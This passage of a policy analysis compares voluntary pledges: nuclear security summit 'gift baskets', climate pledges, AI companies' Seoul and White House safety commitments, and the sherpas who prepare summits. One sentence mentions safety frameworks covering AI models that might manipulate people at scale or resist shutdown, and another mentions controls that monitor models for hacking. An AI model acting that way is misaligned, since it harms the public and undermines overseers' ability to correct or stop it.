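Some gifts, including at least eight of the 67 entries in the 2012 report, were not promises because governments had finished the work before the first summit opened. Chile had already removed its uranium, Finland had received its IAEA security review in June 2009, and the United Arab Emirates had signed its port-security agreement in December 2009. Leaving out those eight lowers the completion rate only from about 80% to 78%, so they don't explain the high rate.

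Easy promises matter more to the compliance rate. Argentina, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam each promised to join a voluntary initiative against nuclear terrorism and did so within two months. South Korea promised to host the next summit, and the researchers marked this as complete before the summit took place. China got full credit for a training centre once it signed an agreement with the United States, although construction had not started. As with the G7 and G20 scores, the rate measures compliance and gives little information about depth.

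The promises to remove uranium were much deeper, but the United States had already been shipping such material home from other countries for years. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that cleared out their highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never took part in a summit, so a country could give up its uranium without a leader having to announce it.

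Defenders of the summits reply that the meetings made things happen sooner. In the Belfer Center's *Progress at The Hague Nuclear Security Summit* (2014), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, compares a summit to having friends over for dinner, which gets you to clean the house. The Obama White House argued that the progress would "almost certainly not all" have happened without this pressure. Both had reasons to think well of the summits, and the White House was judging its own project.

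The dates give their argument some independent support. Mexico and Ukraine both finished removing their uranium in the month of the Seoul summit. Japan promised in 2014 to give up the material at one of its research reactors, and it had removed more than 500 kilograms of uranium and plutonium by the next summit. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence in all three cases. But the evidence that summits sped up removals is stronger than the evidence that they caused them, and American money and diplomacy were probably a large part of the cause.

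### The countries and material left out

Because baskets are voluntary, the states that most need to act can decline to sign. Cann, Davenport and Williams warned in 2014 that baskets could miss "less-motivated countries". By early 2016 Azerbaijan, China, Gabon, India and Saudi Arabia had not signed any. The most demanding basket commits states to meet the aims of the IAEA's security recommendations. It had 35 signatories in 2014, not including Pakistan and Russia, and later became an IAEA document open to all IAEA members.

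Russia's absence was especially serious because in 2012 it had more than 50 research reactors and similar facilities running on highly enriched uranium, and the world's largest civilian stock of the material. A basket signed by every other state would still have left much of the problem unaddressed.

The main reply is that holdouts can join later, as two important ones did. China joined the implementation basket at the 2016 summit, and India followed just after it. NDTV's *India to join nuclear security gift baskets* reported that India was also joining baskets on smuggling and on sharing good practice. A communiqué would not have bound Russia or Pakistan to anything stricter either, since both could have blocked stricter wording. But few states signed on after the summits ended. Holgate, writing in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' 2018 report, saw little further progress on the implementation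 basket after India and China joined, despite repeated diplomatic pressure. Open membership seems to work best while leaders still have a summit to prepare for.

The summits' focus on civil material also left out most of the world's supply, which is military. The United States had about 610 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in 2012 and had set aside only about 20 tonnes of it for civilian use. Bunn wrote after the last summit that governments had made no progress towards a common commitment to secure all weapons and weapons-usable material, wherever it was.

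It was reasonable to start with civilian material. Many research reactors were at universities and civilian institutes, some of which had far weaker security than a weapons site. Fewer than ten countries have military stocks, and Holgate argues that bodies with universal membership have been poor places to discuss them. She suggests that the United States, Britain and France could first agree on ways to reassure others, then bring in China and Russia. Her proposal seems sensible, but it addresses a problem the summits did not solve, since they reduced the easier risk and left the larger military stocks to the governments that owned them.

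### Vague baskets and lasting gifts

Many baskets were also vague, even though dropping the need for consensus allowed groups to be precise. Cann, Davenport and Williams found that the Seoul baskets with specific actions made more progress than those with loose commitments and no milestones or reporting. Four countries working on a new reactor fuel had produced fuel powder for testing by 2014, while signatories of a general statement on nuclear terrorism had mainly held workshops. Bunn complained that many of the 2016 baskets also had few specifics or deadlines.

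Some gifts have also lasted better than others. By 2018, Holgate wrote, working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. In 2026 she still described many of the achievements as irreversible, but the habit of bringing new pledges to each meeting had not survived the move to IAEA ministerial conferences. Uranium that has left a country is hard to bring back, but other gifts can lapse more easily. A training centre needs money every year, a workshop is a single event, and even a ratification can be undone. Kutchesfahani and colleagues record that Armenia accepted the nuclear protection amendment in 2013 and withdrew in 2016.

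This limits what the AI summits can borrow. A government can easily copy the form by announcing its own promise or getting a group to back a joint text, but it is harder to find an AI promise that can be finished once and for all. A promise to test frontier models is more like a training centre, since it lasts only as long as a government pays the staff and companies give them access.

### Group pledges at the climate conferences

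AI companies brought their own pledges to the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but the group pledges made at UN climate conferences have had longer to produce results. Three of the best known, on methane, forests and coal, date from the Glasgow conference of November 2021. Unlike most house gifts, these pledges set goals for a whole group or the whole world, and their results so far have been much worse.

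The United States and the EU led the Global Methane Pledge, which more than 100 countries joined at Glasgow and about 160 had joined by late 2025. Its members promised to work together to cut the world's emissions of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, by at least 30% from the 2020 level by 2030. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that emissions in 2030 would be about 5% above the 2020 level under existing laws, and about 8% below it if countries carried out all their published plans.

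The pledge gives no country a share of the 30%, so nobody can tell which government is breaking it. It also has the holdout problem, since China, India and Russia, all among the largest emitters, had not joined. Even a founder's commitment can weaken, as when the US Congress in 2025 postponed a federal charge on methane from oil and gas operations until 2034.

Holdouts were less of a problem for the forest pledge, in which more than 140 countries, including Brazil, China, Indonesia and Russia, promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. Within days, Indonesia's environment minister objected to reading the pledge as a promise of zero deforestation. The Forest Declaration Assessment, a yearly review by research and campaign groups, found that the world lost about 8.1 million hectares of forest in 2024, 63% above the level needed to stay on track for the 2030 goal.

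Brazil has done better than the world as a whole. Annual forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. But Jair Bolsonaro's government signed the pledge, and the sharp fall came after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva replaced him in 2023 and strengthened enforcement. The change of government probably contributed much more to the fall than the pledge did.

Countries again reached agreement on the coal pledge by leaving room for everyone's existing plans. More than 40 promised to phase out coal power without emissions capture, in the 2030s for major economies and the 2040s for the rest, "or as soon as possible thereafter". Australia, China, India and the United States did not sign. Poland signed, then said it would keep its existing plan to close its mines by 2049. Britain, the host, closed its last coal power station in September 2024, ahead of the deadline, but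 it had announced in 2015, six years before Glasgow, that it planned to end coal power.

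## Promises made by AI companies

The most specific promises at the AI summits have come from companies. On 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The developers included Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu. The commitments took the form of a "gift basket", the nuclear security summits' term for a joint pledge that only volunteers had to accept.

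Hosts turn to companies because governments can promise little about models they neither own nor regulate. None of the 16 companies that signed had its headquarters in Britain, and only Naver and Samsung were South Korean. The voluntary text needed no legislation, and companies could sign it even if their governments stayed out. Zhipu signed, for example, although China did not endorse the ministers' statement at the same summit.

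### How a company's promise differs from a state's

Companies change more easily than states. Ukraine, which promised to give up its uranium, would still exist as a state after its next election. Inflection AI signed at Seoul two months after Microsoft had hired its chief executive and most of its staff. xAI signed as an independent company and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. The Seoul text has no provision for a sale, a merger or a change of business.

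Competition also matters more for AI companies' promises than for nuclear security pledges. A company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a country that gives up research uranium loses little if its neighbour keeps some.

Outsiders also find a company's promise harder to check. American technicians helped load Ukraine's uranium onto trains and aircraft and knew when it had gone. Anyone can read a company's published safety framework, but mostly only the company knows whether its staff followed it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of AI models that anyone can download, concluded that there was no way to verify whether companies applied their frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. A company's home government could demand answers, but that government is often not the summit's host.

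### What the Seoul commitments require

The text has eight numbered paragraphs, according to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. The first four contain most of the substance:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models come.
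3. It describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
4. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

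The other paragraphs cover investment in safety, internal accountability and openness to outsiders. Each company also had to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and testers find that a new model has that ability. The company could add filters, test again and release the model if the filters work. If they kept failing, it would have to shelve a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On paper, this promise requires much more than anything the states signed at the same summit.

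The wording gives companies several ways to avoid the commitments. They apply only to "frontier" models, so a company that falls behind the leaders may have no obligations under them. Each company also sets its own risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, but the Paris statement nine months later contained none.

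The companies also kept the right to change their approach to all eight paragraphs, including the one about stopping, as long as they publish their reasons. It is unclear from the text whether they may change the promises themselves or only how they carry them out.

### The Paris deadline

The deadline seems to have prompted about half of the signers to publish safety frameworks. Three of the 16 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Naver published a framework in August 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit. As with the uranium removals, the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

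Ten of the original 16 companies had published frameworks, if xAI's draft counts. The draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI promised a final version within three months, missed that date and published one in August 2025. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute) were not on METR's list of published frameworks in March 2025, though some had other safety documents. Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type in, which did not include testing what its models could do.

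The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists four more companies that had signed by 7 February 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks, bringing the number of signatories that had done so to 12 out of 20. Governments have published no tally of these frameworks, so outsiders have had to count them.

A published framework can still be poor. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best parts of every framework would have scored only 52%. SaferAI campaigns for stricter rules, and aviation or nuclear power may be too high a standard for an industry this young, but the gap between the companies doesn't depend on the choice of standard.

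Companies that had a framework also didn't always show how they applied it. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own framework, which contained no promise to publish one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google disagreed, and the wording of the promise does little to settle the dispute, because it calls for "public transparency" without setting a date.

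### How companies rewrote their frameworks

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

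This is close to what Downs and colleagues predicted for deep promises without enforcement. The companies didn't have to cheat, because the Seoul text let them rewrite the promise and explain why. A compliance score would probably miss the change, so both companies might still get full marks. The explanations have some value, since outsiders can read what has been given up and argue about it.

The promise most likely to cost a company money weakened over this period, but other revisions added to the promises. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might manipulate people on a large scale or resist being shut down.

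### A scored record: the White House commitments of 2023

Most of these comparisons grade documents rather than conduct. The closest measure of conduct covers an earlier set of promises, which the Biden administration obtained from seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered matters such as red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), information sharing and the security of model weights. They were part of the same diplomacy as the summits. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House's announcement of the second group, presented the commitments as a complement to Britain's upcoming summit and the G7's work on AI.

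One paragraph of the Seoul text lists "current best practices" that the signers will follow, and its eight items match the eight White House commitments in the same order. Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul text had also signed the White House commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest.

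The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The nine companies that also signed at Seoul averaged about 64%.

Security of model weights was the weakest area, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower number fits their other results, because three companies met two of the three indicators and two others must have met one each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

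Labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them passed automatically. The eight companies that did averaged 84%.

These scores may be too low because the researchers counted any lack of public evidence as a failure, although the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security might reasonably keep the details to itself. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

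G20 members scored 70% for Rio but fully kept just under half of their sampled promises, so the companies' 53% is in the same range. The comparison is rough because G20 members only have to act, while the companies also had to leave public proof.

The depth problem also applies to this study. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers under 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signers' business better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies were already doing. To isolate the effect of the commitments, the researchers recommend that companies report after six months what they have done on each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

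The companies' 2023 commitments survived a change of government in a limited sense. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments, which by their own terms were to last until regulation covered the same issues. With no arrangement for reporting or checking, however, they could survive because nobody was paying attention to them.

### From promise to law

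Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the scientific report for the AI summits, welcomed the Seoul promises in 2024 but said "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Parts of the Seoul approach have since become law in Europe and two American states.

The EU's AI Act did not result from the Seoul commitments. EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed, after three years of negotiation. The act already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and it left the details to a code of practice.

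Seoul may have had more influence on that code, which independent experts drafted after the summit and published in July 2025. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a framework, define risk levels in advance and use them to decide whether to proceed. These steps closely resemble the Seoul commitments, and the drafters already had a dozen company frameworks to work from. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups.

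Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's AI code of practice, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral, which had missed the Paris summit deadline, signed the code. This suggests that legal pressure influenced at least one company that had not kept its summit pledge.

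California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, comes closest to turning the Seoul promise into a statute. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and a company that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. California's legislators noted that leading companies already published such frameworks voluntarily, and cited inconsistent reporting as a reason to require publication.

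It is much less clear whether the Seoul summit deserves credit for California's law. State legislators first proposed a frontier AI law in February 2024, three months before the summit, and three companies had written frameworks by then or were about to. The governor vetoed that bill, which would have imposed heavier duties. The version that passed mostly requires companies to do what many had already promised, which probably made it easier to accept. Seoul spread the practice of writing frameworks to more companies, and state politicians turned it into law for their own reasons. California would probably have passed a law without Seoul, though legislators might have had fewer existing frameworks to point to.

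The California law also kept a weakness from the Seoul text. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law can stop a company from ignoring its promise but not from weakening it. Outsiders can still invoke the law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face have done so.

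At the federal level, company promises are now part of official practice but are not law. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order of 2 June then led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration kept confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking the president to publish it. The framework reportedly includes a 30-day review, but companies working with open models were unsure whether they could submit those models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Because the framework is confidential, the public cannot tell whether anyone is following it, a defect it shares with the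 2023 commitments.

Some companies have asked for binding rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared two proposals published eight days apart. Anthropic proposed testing based on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release. Congress has enacted neither proposal, and Duball reports that Congress remains at an impasse while President Trump opposes new legislation.

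### New Delhi's narrower promises

At the February 2026 summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signers included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group. IAPP's *AI Impact Summit showcases global vision toward responsible AI* gives the titles of the two commitments as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations".

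Companies promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, to help governments judge the effect on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultures. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these a pair of safety commitments, which is generous. Testing in more languages can expose safety failures that English tests miss, but neither promise commits a company to limit what a model may do or to hold one back.

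These promises are also fairly easy for the largest signers to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies in 2025 of how people use their models. Smaller companies may have more work to do.

The New Delhi text has a better reporting arrangement than Seoul's. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*, companies should publish their usage findings by the Geneva summit and report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework. This will make it possible to see which companies kept their promises. But the hosts did not ask companies to report on the Seoul promises in the same way, so the New Delhi promises, which are easier to keep, are also easier to check.

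### The White House accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the signers agreed developers should have. Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks those controls, an external auditor assesses them independently, and a committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers.

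Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, sharply criticised the accord's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. Martin also found the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation, with questions still open.

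Martin's objection was fair when he made it, two days after the signing, but the government has since followed up. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force met the companies on 3 December to agree on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place.

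The last pledge is weaker, since companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan also notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on 30 December and still have no findings a year later.

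| Promise | Companies | Main content | Deadline | Arranged check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Eight safety practices | None | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16, later 20 | Published framework with risk thresholds | Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Sarvam AI | Usage statistics, multilingual testing | Next summit, for the statistics | Existing reporting channels |
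| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, safety team, auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors whom the companies hire; task force meetings |

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord has no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. Its first steps, such as having an auditor by New Year, are easier to verify. It also covers fewer companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in both 2023 and 2024, are absent, as is every developer based outside the United States.

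The largest difference between the accord and the Seoul commitments is who collected the promises. All six signers of the accord are American, and the U.S. government was able to call them back to a meeting two months later. It also buys their products and could support legislation, which Mascellino reports the accord left open as a later step. Britain and South Korea had no comparable leverage over most of the companies that signed at Seoul. The U.S. advantage lasts only while the administration cares about the subject, and the president who signed the accord calls it "morally binding" and wants companies to police themselves.

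## Sherpas and the preparation of a summit

A government task force follows up between meetings with the six companies that signed the White House accord on their promises. When many governments make the promises, much of that work falls to the sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives. The name comes from the Sherpa people of the Himalayas, who guide climbers and carry their loads. A sherpa can't make the final decision on an agreement, but can prepare so much of it that the leader has little left to settle.

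### Where the role came from

Sherpas are as old as the G7. In November 1975 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, invited a handful of leaders to the château of Rambouillet to talk about the world economy. He had taken part in private talks among finance ministers and wanted something just as intimate, with few officials. *The G7 summits*, a Margaret Thatcher Foundation history based on declassified records, explains that the leaders needed something to show for the meeting, so each sent an emissary ahead to prepare the conclusions. The British ambassador said of Giscard's plan that "the mandarins were compressed rather than suppressed". The emissaries first met at the Carlton hotel in New York, and officials called them the Carlton Group.

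Some of the emissaries were not civil servants. President Gerald Ford and Giscard chose people they trusted, whatever their rank. Ford sent George Shultz, who had left the US government the year before. The delegation list in the University of Toronto's *Rambouillet Summit* names Raymond Barre as Giscard's envoy. Barre was an economist, and Giscard made him prime minister nine months later.

Two of the next summits suggest how much early preparation matters. Senior politicians gave little thought to the content of the May 1977 London summit until April. The British prime minister, James Callaghan, admitted a year later that the leaders' targets and promises had not amounted to very much. Preparations for the Bonn summit of July 1978 were well under way by March. In early April President Jimmy Carter's sherpa, Henry Owen, worked out the outline of a bargain with the German chancellor, Helmut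 Schmidt. Germany would stimulate its economy by up to 1% of national output, and the United States would let its oil prices rise to world levels by 1980. When the leaders met, they had little left to argue about. The comparison is a little unfair to London, because Schmidt was hosting the Bonn summit and wanted it to succeed.

By the late 1990s the preparations took a year and involved hundreds of people. The G20 adopted the same system when its leaders began to meet in 2008, and the nuclear security summits borrowed it from both groups.

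### How the network does its work

A sherpa is useful to other sherpas only if they believe that he or she speaks for the leader. Emory Cox, the American G20 sherpa, is also a special assistant to President Trump (Palm Oil Magazine, *Back to Basics*, 2026). Philippe Étienne was President Emmanuel Macron's diplomatic adviser while serving as French sherpa for the G7 and G20 (World Policy Conference profile, 2024). Holgate, the chief American organiser of the nuclear summits, says a sherpa also had to be able to get the rest of the government to deliver what the leader had promised.

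Other governments give the job of sherpa to whoever holds a particular post. *The Group of Eight and the European Union* (1998) reports that Canada had given it to the top civil servant in its foreign ministry since 1992, and that Japan always gave it to the foreign ministry's highest economic official. Each sherpa had two deputies, called sous-sherpas, one from the foreign ministry and one from the finance ministry.

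Sherpas schedule their meetings backward from the summit date. G7 sherpas in the 1990s met four or five times a year. The sherpas for this month's G20 summit, who first met a year ago, discussed the draft declaration at their third meeting, in Washington around the start of October, according to *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. South Africa held its third sherpa meeting in June 2025, five months before its summit. The nuclear summits allowed more time, and sherpas began work on the spring 2016 summit in October 2014.

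Bluffs are harder to sustain when the same people keep meeting, because a sherpa who invents a "red line" in March has to defend it to the same colleagues in June. Former G7 sherpas remembered relaxed meetings in which they trusted one another enough to speak openly about their concerns. They enjoyed the job, which may have made their memories more favorable, but their accounts fit the way repeated bargaining usually works.

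Most of the bargaining is over a draft that the host circulates and the others propose changes to. Where they disagree, the rival wordings stay in the text in square brackets. If some governments want to "phase out" a subsidy and others want to "reduce" it, both phrases stay until someone gives way or finds a third. Officials remove the easy brackets first and pass the rest up to the sherpas, who try to leave only one or two for their leaders to settle.

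Before the first nuclear summit, one of the hardest disputes was over whether the communiqué should mention military material. *Improving Nuclear Security* (Loukianova, 2015) reports that the negotiators settled on a sentence saying that states were responsible for securing all nuclear material, including the material in weapons. Everyone could sign it because it required nothing new of the states with weapons. Sherpas are good at finding words that close a dispute, but a weakness of this method is that the underlying disagreement can remain, as it did over military stocks six years later.

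When the sherpas have done their job, leaders have little left to do. They spent only a few hours discussing nuclear security together at the 2016 summit, according to Joan Rohlfing in *Nuclear Security Summits*. Rohlfing heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that worked closely with the series. At The Hague in 2014, leaders had time for an exercise in responding to an imaginary radiological incident, which may have taught them more than another round of prepared speeches.

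### Four ways to prepare

The G20 prepares its summits in two parallel tracks. In the finance track, deputies prepare meetings of finance ministers and central bank governors. The sherpa track handles everything else, from health to tourism. Each track has working groups of officials, whose proposals go to ministers and then into the leaders' declaration. In 2025 the sherpa track had 15 working groups and the finance track had six.

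G20 members prefer the finance track to the sherpa track. In the survey for the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025), 80% were unhappy with the number of sherpa-track groups, while only 15% were unhappy with the number in the finance track. Members also said the finance track keeps long projects going by having two countries co-chair a group. By contrast, South Africa put the G20's recent work on AI in a temporary task force, a format that only 30% of members consider effective.

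Preparation for the nuclear summits was simpler because they had only one subject. Each government had a sherpa, a sous-sherpa and more junior officials, whom participants called "yaks". Holgate recalls that sherpas spent much of their time on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating, while she and the other sous-sherpas negotiated the communiqué and identified national pledges. Many of the negotiators came from the agencies that dealt with nuclear security at home, so they knew what their governments could deliver.

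The climate conferences have too many parties for a small circle of sherpas, so negotiators meet between conferences in bodies set up under the treaty. A permanent secretariat runs the meetings and keeps the documents. Ministers usually arrive in the second week. This system continues when leaders change, but a negotiator from an environment ministry may not know what a president would accept in the final hours of negotiation.

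The AI summits have relied on envoys. For Bletchley, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, appointed the technology investor Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former G7 and G20 sherpa. Macron chose Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, for Paris, and the Swiss have picked a physicist for Geneva. These envoys have plenty of standing, but each works for one host on one summit. A new host inherits no established group of counterparts who have already negotiated with one another, which is one reason some have proposed a secretariat for the series.

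The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement at the Paris AI summit. A proper sherpa network would have warned the hosts earlier, but it might not have changed the result, because the Trump administration had been in office for only three weeks and had little interest in what its predecessor's officials had negotiated.

### Copenhagen: leaders arrive at the end

The UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009 is the usual example of a badly prepared summit, although the parties had held nine rounds of talks over the previous two years. They were supposed to agree on what would follow the first round of emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, which ended in 2012. By June 2009 the main negotiating text was nearly 200 pages long. When the conference opened, negotiators still disagreed about how much rich countries should cut their emissions and whether to write one new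 agreement or two.

Close to 115 leaders came for the last three days, from 16 to 18 December. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), Connie Hedegaard, the Danish minister who had been presiding, handed over to her prime minister on the morning of the 16th. The Danish hosts announced the same day that they would present their own versions of the texts. Many countries objected because they had not yet had a chance to consider the negotiating group's report. A plenary due at 1 pm opened at about 10 pm, and the chair of the main group told delegates that the text needed more work.

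The leaders then tried to reach in two days the agreement that negotiators had not reached in two years. Obama spent 13 hours in direct talks, according to Grist, an environmental news site. On the Friday night a small group of leaders produced the Copenhagen Accord, which was not based on either of the negotiating groups' texts. Martin Khor, a campaigner for developing countries, puts the number of countries in the room at 26 in *Copenhagen climate summit ends in discord*. He argued that the secrecy of this meeting caused the conference to end in disarray.

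The other parties had to respond to the accord overnight. Most negotiating groups supported it, but Venezuela, Sudan, Cuba, Nicaragua and Bolivia objected. Because the conference works by consensus, the parties agreed only to "take note" of the document after a closing session of nearly 13 hours.

Still, the Copenhagen Accord included the goal of limiting warming to 2°C, and countries listed their own targets under it. It also provided for four new bodies, including a climate fund, according to the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Climate Change Conference*. The parties formally adopted much of this a year later in Cancún, and the Green Climate Fund is still financing projects. So a chaotic summit can produce something durable if a permanent process exists to continue its work.

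### Paris: leaders open the conference

The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, thought that leaders had come to Copenhagen badly prepared, so he and the French hosts of the 2015 conference worked on them well in advance. Any leaders who came to Paris would come at the start, to avoid what the Lincoln Daily News called "a scramble at the end".

About 150 leaders opened the conference on 30 November, with three minutes each to speak. They also announced plans that needed nobody else's consent, such as India's launch of a solar alliance, which Darby and King reported in *On day one of UN summit in Paris* (2015). Some of the more useful work was private. Several leaders, including Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, assured Ban beforehand that their countries would not block a deal, according to the World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015).

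After the leaders left, the negotiators resumed work on the text. In the final week the conference president, Foreign Minister Laurent Fabius, asked about a dozen ministers to broker the main disputes. They typically worked in pairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Brun (2016), who was a member of the Norwegian delegation, describes this process in *Conference Diplomacy*.

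Norway's minister and her partner from Saint Lucia handled the talks on how ambitious the agreement should be. Small island states wanted a limit of 1.5°C, which some oil producers strongly opposed. Negotiators settled this by linking it to a separate dispute over compensation for climate damage. The United States and other rich countries accepted 1.5°C as an aspiration in return for wording that made clear the provisions on damage created no new liability. A negotiator responsible for only one of these topics could not have made that trade.

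On 12 December, with only Nicaragua objecting, the parties adopted the Paris Agreement, a treaty that requires every party to set a target and update it regularly.

### What else was different

Paris differed from Copenhagen in several other ways, some of which probably mattered more than when leaders attended, so the comparison does not show that leaders should always attend at the start.

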